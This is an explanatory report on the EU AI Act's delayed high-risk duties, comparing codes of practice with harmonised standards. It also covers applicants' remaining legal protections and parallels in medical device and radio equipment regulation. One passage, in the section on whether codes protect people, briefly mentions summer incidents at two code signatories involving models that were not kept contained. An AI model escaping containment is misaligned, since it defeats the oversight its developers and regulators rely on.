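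The AI Office did meet another of the chairs' requests. When enforcement began, it launched a dedicated channel for employees to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who knows that a published test result is misleading could be more useful to the AI Office than several extra inspectors.

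Providers of recruitment software will also assess their own products, so self-declaration is not limited to codes. A standard would give an authority firmer criteria for checking a company, but it would not remove the need for checks.

### The code on AI-generated content

A second code covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. Under Article 50 of the Act, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes (realistic but false images or recordings) must label them. These duties began on 2 August 2026. By the next day, the Commission had published a first list of more than 180 signatories to the code, far more than the code for general-purpose models has.

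Its legal status is similar. The Commission assesses whether following the code is enough to meet the duties, and can issue common rules if it finds the code inadequate. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code by implementing act. The Commission also designed icons for labelling AI content, but Soares notes that using them is voluntary.

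Here lawmakers combined a code with a short delay. The Omnibus gave providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to introduce the machine-readable marks. An image generator launched in May therefore had four more months, while one launched on 5 August had to mark its images from the first day. Unlike the exemption for older high-risk systems, this one ended on a fixed date, whether or not the provider had changed its product. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that providers needed time to adapt without disrupting the market, and did not cite missing technical detail as a reason.

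### Is a code faster, and does it protect people as well?

A code is clearly faster to produce than a standard. The general-purpose code took less than a quarter of the time that EN 18286 needed from request to citation. That comparison somewhat overstates the code's advantage, because its drafters started after the Act was final, while JTC 21 spent more than a year working from a draft law. Counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, EN 18286 took about 26 months to reach citation, while the code took 11 months to reach publication.

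The subject of the code also made the work quicker. Like EN 18286, the safety chapter is mainly about how a company organises its work, which was the easiest of the high-risk subjects to standardise. Nobody has shown that a group of independent experts could settle in nine months how to test recruitment software for bias. They might well produce a code that required the company to choose a test and justify its choice. Such a code would be quick to write but would leave open much of what the standards are supposed to settle.

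It is harder to judge whether a code protects people as well as a standard would. The summer's incidents involved two signatories, so signing does not guarantee that a company keeps its models contained. But the incidents happened before or shortly after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and there is no way of knowing whether a standard would have prevented them. The lack of a presumption of conformity mainly disadvantages companies. It may even benefit the public, because the AI Office can question a signatory's safety measures without first overcoming a legal presumption in the signatory's favour.

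A code of practice, even one of uncertain strength, has protected people better than waiting for standards would have. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in about June 2030. If the duties had depended on that citation, the Commission would have had no power in 2026 to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their compliance.

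Codes could not simply replace the missing standards for high-risk systems. The general-purpose code has one main enforcer, the Commission, and its safety chapter was written for about a dozen companies that can meet regularly in a taskforce. High-risk systems come from a much larger and more varied group of providers, and authorities in 27 countries will supervise most of these systems. Without a presumption of conformity, each authority could decide for itself whether following a code was enough. A code also would not exempt the company selling facial recognition for railway stations from assessment by a notified body.

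## What protects people until the high-risk rules apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left most other EU law unchanged. A job applicant whom recruitment software ranks too low in early 2027 can still rely on data protection and equality law. The postponed duties would have required more testing before employers used the software and given a better chance of finding out what went wrong.

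### The duties that are not yet in force

Each duty addresses a fairly specific way AI systems can harm people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, contains the requirements for the systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the duties of employers and other deployers.

| Duty | What it involves | Harm it should prevent or reveal |
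|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider looks for foreseeable risks, including to children and vulnerable groups, and tests the system before sale | Harm that nobody thought to look for |
| Data governance | The provider checks training data for bias and gaps | Discrimination learned from past decisions |
| Logging | The system records events, and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Errors that nobody could otherwise reconstruct |
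| Information for deployers | Instructions state the system's accuracy and known limits | Use of a system for things it does badly |
| Human oversight | Trained people can override or stop the system | Blind reliance on a wrong result |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs consistently and resists faults and attacks | Wrong or manipulated results |
| Informing people | Employers tell workers about the system, and deployers tell people subject to its decisions | Decisions that people can't challenge because they don't know about them |
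| Registration | Providers enter listed systems in an EU database | Systems that operate without public knowledge |
| Serious incident reporting | Providers normally report within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Repeated harm that looks like a series of accidents |

Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The oversight rule for facial recognition is stricter. From December 2027, if cameras in a railway station match a passenger to a name on a watchlist, the operator may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Until then, the AI Act does not require anyone to check the match.

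Incident reporting would matter most for harm that no single customer can see. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes such reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns. One employer might notice only that few older applicants reach an interview, but an authority with reports about the same software from several employers could identify it as the likely cause.

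It is not entirely clear whether incident reporting is formally in force. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, but the articles on registration, incident reporting and the right to an explanation are not in those sections. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date did not change. But these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes recruitment software high-risk does not apply until December 2027. On the most natural reading, its providers have nothing to register or report before then.

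### The law that already applies

The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They cover certain kinds of social scoring, the collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions, the Commission counted recruitment as part of the workplace. An employer therefore may not use software that judges an applicant's excitement about the job from her face in a video interview.

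Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, and normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The prohibition that sets these limits also requires police to complete the fundamental rights impact assessment described in Article 27, a high-risk rule that does not yet apply in any other case.

The AI Act's prohibitions do not cover ranking CVs, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more for most applicants. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. An employer can rely on exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the applicant can then generally demand human review and contest the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if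 a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking that recruiters rarely question.

The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A person subject to an automated decision can ask which procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, and the company can't refuse simply by calling them trade secrets.

These rules may change during the delay. The Commission has proposed a separate law that would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. That proposal was still before the Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

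EU equality law bans discrimination in recruitment on grounds of sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, whether a person or a program makes the selection. It also covers indirect discrimination, which may occur when software marks down gaps in a CV and so puts women at a disadvantage without an adequate reason. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

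Older product laws still apply to AI inside regulated products, so a robot must not crush a worker, whether or not AI controls it. The European Parliament and Council describe the AI Act as adding protection against risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders. People go without that added protection for now. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must also take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for sectors such as aviation and motor vehicles. This duty has applied since July 2026, but it protects nobody until the Commission has written those rules.

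The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and lets people claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage that occurred. The delay weakens this presumption, because someone injured by an AI system in 2027 can't rely on a breach of the AI Act's accuracy or robustness requirements if these do not yet apply to that system.

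### A rejected applicant in early 2027

Suppose a 57-year-old accountant applies for a job in February 2027. Recruitment software ranks her 140th out of 200 applicants, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs. She receives a rejection that does not mention the software.

She may never learn that software was involved. From December 2027, an employer using a high-risk system will have to tell her, but that duty does not yet apply in February. The GDPR requires the employer to tell her about decisions based solely on automated processing, but the employer may reply that a recruiter made this one. If a chatbot had interviewed her, its provider would have had to make clear that she was talking to a machine. That rule has applied since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but no such rule covers software that ranks CVs in the background.

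If she suspects something, her best first step is to ask the employer for her personal data. The GDPR normally requires the employer to answer within a month, and the answer should include her score or ranking if the employer holds it. To get an explanation of how the software reached that score, she would probably have to argue that the ranking was the real decision, as in *SCHUFA*. Her argument is good because the recruiter never opened her CV, though it would be weaker if the recruiter had read all 200 CVs with the scores beside them.

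The AI Act will partly close this gap. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation of a significant decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so the right still applies when a human makes the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people who can't see how a system decided can't challenge unfair or mistaken results, including in employment. A manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), likewise calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court.

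The new right under Article 86 is likely to achieve less, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's. This is true of fully automated rejections, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. It is less true of the accountant's case, in which a recruiter took part but relied on the software.

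She can also sue for age discrimination, but it would be hard to prove, because one rejection proves little and she doesn't know how other applicants over 55 fared. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or why. But if an employer refuses to give any information, a court may count that against the employer. A provider's bias tests and an employer's logs would help her most, but the AI Act does not yet require either. The GDPR may require the employer to assess the risks of processing her data, but she has no general right to see that assessment.

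An equality body could help her investigate. Under the amended Article 77, it can obtain documents that companies create or maintain under the AI Act. In early 2027 this will give it almost no documents about recruitment software, because providers will not yet have to create them. It will still have any powers that national law gives it.

Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes, but an employer can't breach duties that have not started. Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the Act since July 2026, but a job applicant probably doesn't count as a consumer. The Product Liability Directive is little use to her either, because it doesn't cover discrimination or lost wages on their own.

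She therefore has a right to access her data, possibly a right to human review, and a claim to compensation under data protection or equality law if she can prove her case. But she lacks most of the records that would help her prove it. The next applicant may still have this problem in 2028. If the employer uses a product covered by the exemption for existing systems, neither the right to an explanation nor the duty to keep logs will apply.

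### Evidence of harm so far

Researchers, journalists and courts have documented problems with the kinds of systems the Act lists as high-risk. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants also favoured it, in some conditions up to 90 per cent of the time. The setting was artificial, but the result is a concern because the GDPR distinguishes between automated and human decisions, and a recruiter who makes the final choice may add very little protection.

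In the United States, Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday because he believes its screening tools caused him to be rejected from more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let an age discrimination claim go forward as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the allegation, and the ruling did not decide whether its software discriminates.

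A better-documented case is Amsterdam's attempt to build fair software for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported in June 2025 that an early version wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch nationals. The city corrected for this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the software instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

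Facial recognition shows larger differences. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that police use to search a national database of photographs. In results published in December 2025, the false match rate at one setting was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people.

None of this harm can be attributed to the EU's delay. Two of the cases come from countries outside the EU, one is an experiment, and Amsterdam ended its pilot long before the original start date. Even without the delay, the exemption would have covered systems in use before August 2026. For private customers, the delay mainly affects listed systems that are new or redesigned between August 2026 and December 2027. People affected by AI in regulated products have not lost any protection yet, because the duties for those products were never due to apply before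 August 2027.

It is too early to conclude that the delay has done no harm, though. Only four months have passed since the original date, and discrimination cases usually take much longer to surface. Some harm may never be detected without logs, registration and incident reports.

### What early enforcement might have achieved

The case for waiting is strongest on bias, because a provider can measure it in several reasonable ways that conflict. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply for jobs that require a certificate, which 200 of the older and 400 of the younger applicants have. Software that makes no mistakes selects 20 per cent of the older group and 40 per cent of the younger. It shows no bias if the provider compares error rates, but it favours the young by two to one if the provider compares selection rates. To select 30 per cent of each group, it would have to pick 100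 older people without the certificate and reject 100 younger people who have it.

Without an agreed method, authorities could disagree about which measure to accept, and a provider might spend more on defending its choice than on improving the software. Incident reporting has a similar weakness. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is "serious" and questions whether authorities will interpret the term the same way.

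New York City's experience suggests these fears are realistic. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 in the same group.

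But New York had already settled how to calculate the bias figures. Its law was weak mainly because employers could decide for themselves whether it covered their software and because the city enforced it poorly, so late standards can't be the only obstacle to effective rules.

### Would the standards make systems much safer?

The delay does less harm if the standards would have added little protection. Critics often argue that the standards mostly set procedures, so a company could assess its risks, record its reasons, approve a weak limit and still comply.

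Article 9(8) of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but providers define these themselves. Because the thresholds must be set before testing, a company can't wait for the result and then choose a pass mark just below it, but it can still choose a low one from the start.

CEN-CENELEC presents the procedures as a strength. In its announcement of EN 18286, the quality management standard, it says the text turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and it promises consumers stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". It also says the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But CEN-CENELEC is promoting its own product, and it offers no evidence that the standard reduces harm. There could hardly be any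 yet, since the standard was only published in July.

It still makes sense for standards to set few numerical thresholds. A missed fall in a care home and a badly ranked CV have different consequences, so a single accuracy threshold would be too strict for one system or too lax for the other. Even in recruitment, the right threshold depends on what the software is trying to predict. But this is a weaker argument against thresholds for particular uses. A standard could, for instance, limit the false match rate of facial recognition systems, which engineers can measure.

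Common measurement methods would help even if they set no limits. Providers will have to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions. If one recruitment company reports 92 per cent agreement with past hiring decisions and another reports 85 per cent success in predicting job performance, an employer can't tell which product is better. The first product may just be repeating old prejudices. A standard that made both companies measure the same thing would give employers a reason to prefer the safer product.

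The standards would probably do most to improve the work of careless providers, who may not test for bias at all now. They would do less about a provider that tests properly and sells a poor system anyway. No law limited how biased Amsterdam's welfare software could be, but the city dropped the software after its tests revealed bias. A company that has already promised software to customers has less reason to drop it, and normally no outsider has to see the test results before recruitment software is sold.

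## Medical devices after 2017

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, which covers products from sticking plasters to pacemakers, began to apply on 26 May 2021, before the Commission had cited any standards under it. Device manufacturers, notified bodies and hospitals have had more than five years of experience with a law that lacks a full set of standards, while nobody can yet observe how the AI Act's high-risk duties work without one.

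### Why the EU replaced its device rules

Three Directives from the 1990s previously governed medical devices. They followed the New Approach and relied on notified bodies to assess the riskier products. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Its notified body had approved medical-grade silicone, and years of announced visits to the factory had not uncovered the switch. According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), the implants harmed thousands of women worldwide.

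The PIP scandal was the main reason for the reform, but a better standard would not have stopped a company deliberately breaking the existing rules. Other cases exposed weaknesses in the rules. Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes reached patients after too little clinical research. The Commission also found that member states supervised notified bodies unevenly and that manufacturers reported problems inconsistently.

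Lawmakers adopted the new Regulation on 5 April 2017. It requires stronger clinical evidence, closer monitoring after sale, and unannounced factory inspections by notified bodies. Every notified body also had to apply for designation again, under stricter conditions, just as its work on each device was growing.

### No standards on the first day

The Regulation was originally due to apply from 26 May 2020. The European Commission's first request for standards, M/565, is dated 15 May 2020 (*Commission Implementing Decision of 15.5.2020 on a standardisation request*, 2020). That was eleven days before the Regulation was due to apply and more than three years after lawmakers adopted it.

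CEN and CENELEC rejected the Commission's standardization request on 16 June. BSI's *Developments in the standardization request for harmonized standards* gives two main reasons. The Commission wanted the standards to cover only the requirements of the EU's device laws, and to use definitions that matched those laws. But most European device standards are copies of international ones. A company that sells pacemakers in Europe, Japan and the United States wants one standard for all three, and the Commission's conditions would have made the European version differ from the others.

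The Commission issued a second request, M/575, on 14 April 2021. It asked for revisions of 201 existing standards and for 27 new ones within three years, according to Mezher (2021), in *MDR/IVDR*. AgencyIQ's *New MDR/IVDR standardization request adds standards, moves deadlines* explains that the two sides compromised on definitions, allowing a standard to differ from the law if an annex dealt with the difference. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request on 12 May, two weeks before the Regulation began to apply.

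The first citations followed on 19 July 2021, according to Medtech Insight's *First Harmonized Standards Published For Both MDR And IVDR*. The Regulation had by then applied for nearly eight weeks. The first list was short and dealt mostly with sterilisation. The standard on risk management, which almost every manufacturer uses, was not cited until May 2022.

Most of the standards the European Commission has requested under the Regulation have not yet been cited. Its *Standardisation state of play* (2024) counted 26 cited standards in October 2024, 9 per cent of the 277 items requested by then. A year later there were 36. At ten a year, the remaining items would take about 24 years, but the request expires in December 2028. The pace may improve, since standards tend to arrive in batches. In July 2026 the Commission drafted an eleventh amendment to add more standards to its list.

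### What manufacturers used instead

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the procedure a manufacturer must follow depends on how risky the device is, so the missing standards did not change it. A pacemaker needs a notified body whether or not standards exist. Under the AI Act, however, a company selling facial recognition for railway stations cannot assess itself if the standard is missing.

Manufacturers also had plenty of older material to use. The Regulation repeatedly refers to the "state of the art", meaning what experts currently accept as good practice, and an international standard is good evidence of that even if the Commission has not cited it. In the summer of 2021, a pacemaker company could choose between the 2012 edition of the risk management standard, which the Commission had cited under the old Directives, and the 2019 edition, which was more up to date but had no legal effect.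 The company would normally follow the 2019 edition. This gave it no presumption of conformity, but its notified body knew the text well and would rarely object. Providers of recruitment software, by contrast, have nothing as well established for measuring bias.

The main new source of detail was the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the member states' authorities and is chaired by the Commission. It has published more than 100 guidance documents since 2017. The group's own guide to standards, *MDCG 2021-5 Rev. 1*, points out that these documents are not binding. In the Commission's public consultation, only about 41 per cent of respondents agreed that the guidance on medical devices brought legal clarity. Of 324 organisations and individuals who answered a separate call for evidence, 112 wanted clearer, binding guidance and more agreement between countries.

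The Commission could have expected this. According to its evaluation, authorities had already tried to repair the old Directives with voluntary working groups and non-binding guidance, which proved unsuitable for enforcing a high level of patient safety. The new Regulation gave the coordination group a formal legal basis but left its guidance non-binding.

### Common specifications, and duties that waited for them

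The Commission had a stronger tool in common specifications, which Article 9 of the Regulation allows it to adopt if standards are missing or insufficient, or if there is a public health concern. These conditions are much looser than those in the AI Act, but the specifications have much the same legal effect as they do under that Act.

The European Commission has used its power to adopt common specifications for only a few subjects, including the reprocessing of single-use devices. The BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, called the need for common specifications urgent and argued that standards were not an adequate substitute from a clinical point of view. For example, a standard for a heart valve may explain how to test the material for wear, but doctors also want to know how many patients a manufacturer should study, for how long, and what complication rate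 is acceptable.

Some products look like medical devices but have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and cosmetic skin fillers. Lawmakers wanted the Regulation to cover them because they carry similar risks. But under Article 1(2) of the consolidated text (European Union, 2026), the Regulation applies to these products only once common specifications for them apply. The Commission had to adopt the specifications by 26 May 2021. It adopted them in December 2022, and they took effect in June 2023.

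The duties for these products depended on the technical detail, and there was no final date on which they would begin without it. Wrinkle fillers stayed outside the Regulation for about two years after it began to apply to medical devices. If the Commission had met its deadline, they could have been covered by about the end of 2021. Companies never faced a duty without the detail, but the Commission's delay left their customers without the Regulation's protection for longer.

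### Notified bodies fill the rest

For most devices, the remaining questions went to notified bodies. Suppose a company wants to sell a new knee implant and has followed 80 patients for two years. The Regulation requires sufficient clinical evidence but sets no minimum for this implant. If the notified body wants 200 patients and five years, the company can argue, or apply to another notified body and lose time. It cannot sell the implant in the EU without a certificate, so the notified body effectively sets the minimum.

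Another notified body might have accepted the 80 patients. The BioMed Alliance warns that manufacturers of similar devices cannot count on similar results from different bodies. The European Commission reports that manufacturers and other companies in the sector were more likely to disagree than agree that assessments had become more consistent since the Directives. Companies that struggled to get certificates have a reason to complain, but the Commission reached the same conclusion from other evidence. National authorities supervise notified bodies in different ways, and no central authority corrects the differences.

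Authorities also have no quick way to settle whether a product counts as a medical device or which risk class it belongs to. They can consult each other under an informal procedure, but it takes 347 days on average and produces no binding answer. The Regulation created formal EU procedures for such questions, but nobody had used them by the time of the evaluation.

### The two postponements

Lawmakers changed the Regulation's main dates twice, first moving the start of the new rules and then giving older devices more time to comply.

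| | Regulation (EU) 2020/561 | Regulation (EU) 2023/607 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | April 2020 | March 2023 |
| What moved | Start of most duties | Deadline for devices with certificates under the old Directives |
| Old date | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2024 |
| New date | 26 May 2021 | End of 2027 for high-risk devices, end of 2028 for most others |
| Main reason | The pandemic | Risk of shortages, because certification was too slow |
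| Conditions for manufacturers | None | Several, including an application to a notified body |

Lawmakers first postponed the new rules in the spring of 2020, when hospitals needed ventilators and protective equipment, and the authorities and manufacturers preparing for the rules had more urgent work. The delay applied to every company, whether or not its products were useful against COVID-19. Lawmakers also allowed the Commission to extend national emergency exemptions across the EU, so that a device could be sold without the usual assessment if public health required it.

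By late 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new Regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 certificates under the old Directives were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. Without a change, hospitals could have lost access to many devices that had no known fault. The Commission proposed an extension on 6 January 2023, and it became law on 20 March, in less than a third of the time the Digital Omnibus took.

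This time manufacturers had to earn the extra years. Consider a company that makes balloon catheters for newborns with heart defects and holds a certificate under the old Directives. It can sell the catheter until the end of 2027 if:

- the catheter still meets the old rules and poses no unacceptable risk;
- the company does not significantly change its design or purpose;
- the company had a quality management system that met the new Regulation by 26 May 2024;
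- it applied to a notified body by that date and signed a contract with it by 26 September 2024.

A company that took no steps to comply lost its right to sell in May 2024. Lawmakers could therefore give manufacturers more time without rewarding those that had no intention of complying. The AI Act's exemption for existing systems does not require companies to take any such steps.

The extension also removed the deadline for selling off devices already in the supply chain, so that distributors did not have to throw away safe stock. In October 2024 the Commission told the European Parliament (2024) that its measures so far were not "a sustainable long-term solution".

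### How much of the delay came from late standards?

The COVID-19 pandemic caused the first postponement but not the lack of standards. The Commission asked for the standards only shortly before the original start date, so none could have been ready even without the pandemic. The dispute with CEN and CENELEC then delayed them by almost another year.

The shortage of notified bodies also began before the pandemic. Bodies could apply for designation from 26 November 2017, and designation has taken 1,041 days on average. A body that applied on the first day and took the average time would have been designated in early October 2020, more than four months after the Regulation was originally supposed to apply. Some early applicants were designated faster, but too few to handle the work. When the Regulation began to apply, about 20 notified bodies were designated under it, compared with more than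 50 under the old Directives. There were 36 in January 2023 and 51 in October 2025.

The pandemic made this shortage worse by disrupting factory visits and clinical studies. Manufacturers contributed too. In a survey of notified bodies, 71 per cent said that more than half of the clinical evaluation or performance reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Most certificates that cover both a product and its maker's quality management system take 13 to 24 months, and manufacturers account for about half of that time. Notified bodies clearly did not cause all of the delay, although they do have an interest in blaming manufacturers.

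Late standards may explain some of the poor applications, since a manufacturer without clear criteria can't easily tell when its file is complete. They probably explain little of the second postponement, because certification recovered while most of the standards were still missing. By October 2025, the Commission had cited only about 13 per cent of the standards it had requested, but notified bodies had regained roughly the capacity they had under the Directives, and people in the industry no longer saw capacity as a main problem for medical devices.

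Similar devices can face different demands, a problem that more staff did not solve. The lack of agreed detail is a more convincing explanation here. Even so, standards would have only partly solved the problem, because many of the hardest disagreements concern clinical evidence, for which the medical societies want common specifications.

### Did patients gain or lose?

A delay can harm patients if unsafe older devices stay on sale, or if useful ones disappear because their makers can't or won't meet the new rules. The evidence on both harms is limited.

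Some devices may stay on the market under their old certificates until the end of 2028, more than eleven years after lawmakers decided that the old rules were too weak. Their makers must follow the new Regulation's rules on reporting serious incidents and monitoring products after sale, but do not yet have to produce the stronger clinical evidence it requires. The new system of unique identification numbers does not cover these devices, so if a hospital discovers a fault in an old implant, tracing others of the same type may be harder.

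The European Commission notes that no major safety crisis has occurred since the new rules were introduced. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that either the rules or the extensions are safe. The EU had no complete statistics on device safety before the reform, so there is no baseline, and the part of its new database that will collect incident reports was not ready for mandatory use at the time of the evaluation. The Commission's claim also depends on what counts as "major". In June 2021, three weeks after the Regulation began to apply, Philips started recalling millions of breathing machines worldwide because foam inside them could break down and be inhaled. Those machines came to market under the old rules, and it is unclear whether an assessment under the new ones would have caught the defect.

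The Commission concludes that the rules have reduced the availability of devices, especially those for small groups of patients. The costs make this plausible. Suppose the maker of the newborns' catheter needs a clinical study costing €500,000 and sells 300 catheters a year. Over five years, the study adds about €333 to the cost of each catheter. For a device that sells 300,000 a year, the same study adds 33 cents. The catheter's maker may stop producing it, even if doctors consider it safe and have no good alternative.

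It is much harder to say how often this has happened. The Commission cannot count the devices on the EU market, now or before the reform, so it cannot calculate what share has left it. It relies heavily on reports from interested groups. Companies and business associations supplied 154 of the 324 responses to its call for evidence, and patient organisations three. In the public consultation, which anyone could answer, 87 per cent of respondents disagreed that the Regulation had contributed to innovation. The Commission acknowledges that people with complaints may have been more likely to take part.

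The best-known industry survey has a similar weakness. In 2022 the trade association MedTech Europe questioned 475 manufacturers, and more than half planned to cut their product ranges. The survey covered a large part of the industry, but it recorded plans at a time when companies were asking for a longer deadline. The extension a few months later may have kept some of those products on the market. A planned withdrawal also isn't necessarily a loss to patients. The company may be replacing an old model, or withdrawing a device that it can't prove works, as the reform intended.

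Broad market figures are also inconclusive. Sales of medical devices in Europe have grown by about 6 per cent a year, which rules out a general collapse in supply. But a catheter that sells 300 units could disappear from the market without noticeably changing that figure.

The EU should eventually have better evidence. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn before interrupting or ending the supply of a device if this could cause serious harm. Four parts of the new database, including the register of devices, became mandatory in May 2026. Until these sources produce results, the risk of shortages is a good reason for a conditional extension, but nobody can show how many patients the extension helped or how many it exposed to inferior devices.

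### The revision proposed in December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to change the Regulation itself. Its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025), published the same day, said that the stronger safety requirements had benefited patients but that compliance costs were disproportionate, particularly for small companies and makers of niche devices.

According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the risk classification of certain devices, create faster routes for breakthrough products and make notified bodies' timetables more predictable. It would also end the requirement that manufacturers renew their certificates every five years. This could give notified bodies more time for new products, but it would remove a regular outside review of old ones. When the Parliament debated the idea in 2024, the Socialists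 and Democrats opposed abolishing recertification without a proper assessment first, according to the S&D Group's *S&Ds*.

The proposal goes further on medical AI than the Digital Omnibus did. It would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's Annex I where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, much as the Omnibus did with machinery. The AI requirements for software used to find tumours in scans, for example, would then come mainly through the device rules.

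The Parliament and the Council have largely settled their positions. In early December 2026 the Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal and added some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament was due to vote that month. The Council adopted its position on 8 December. The same day, the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would leave gaps in safety. The TÜV-Verband represents testing companies that earn money from such checks, but the PIP scandal is a reason to take the warning seriously. *MDR-Reform*, from the industry association Pharma Deutschland, made the opposite complaint, that the Council would keep a duty to recertify.

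The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. The extended deadline for high-risk devices remains 31 December 2027, and manufacturers can't yet be sure which version of the rules they will have to meet by then.

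## Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment and other connected products

For many connected products, the standards determine whether a manufacturer may check its own product or needs a notified body. Much the same is true of facial recognition systems under the AI Act, but not of most medical devices. The EU has already faced this situation with internet-connected radio equipment, and now faces it again with nearly all connected hardware and software.

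The Radio Equipment Directive, 2014/53/EU, covers products that use radio waves to communicate or determine position. It contains three cybersecurity requirements that had no effect until the Commission decided which products they should cover. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) describes the requirements as protecting networks from harm, safeguarding users' personal data and privacy, and preventing fraud. On 29 October 2021 the Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30, which was to bring the requirements into effect on 1 August 2024. The products covered include phones, tablets, cameras, smartwatches and baby monitors, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends cybersecurity deadline for wireless devices*.

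### Why the start moved to August 2025

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards only on 5 August 2022, nine months after it adopted the duties. It gave them until 30 September 2023, less than 14 months, to write the first harmonised standards on these subjects. The two bodies asked for at least nine more months, which would have moved the deadline to the end of June 2024 and left about a month for the Commission to assess and cite the standards and for manufacturers to test their products.

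The European Commission postponed the duties by a year instead. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023* (2023) explains that without harmonised standards, compliance would be "very cumbersome". Under the Directive, a manufacturer may assess its own product against these three requirements only if it has fully applied cited standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Without the delay, every maker of phones, cameras and baby monitors would have needed one from 1 August 2024, and the notified bodies would have had no common standard to assess products against. The case for delay was therefore stronger than for the AI Act, under which most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own systems with or without standards.

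The Commission could also act without negotiating, because the Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated regulation but can't amend it. The Commission adopted the postponement more than a year before the duties were due to begin, and before the standards bodies had missed their deadline. This spared companies the months of uncertainty that preceded the Digital Omnibus. But the Commission could not have kept the date and temporarily let manufacturers assess their own products, because the rule on notified bodies is in the Directive itself.

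Of the 45 responses to the Commission's consultation, 36 came from industry and two from consumer associations. Some respondents worried about insecure wireless devices and wanted the duties to start urgently. The Commission replied that complying without standards would be difficult. That is true, but it does little to help someone who buys an insecure camera. The Commission also noted that some laboratories said they were ready to test products, and that nothing prevented manufacturers from complying early. However, the rules were probably meant for manufacturers that would not do so voluntarily. Other respondents wanted a longer delay, which the Commission refused.

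### EN 18031 and the optional password

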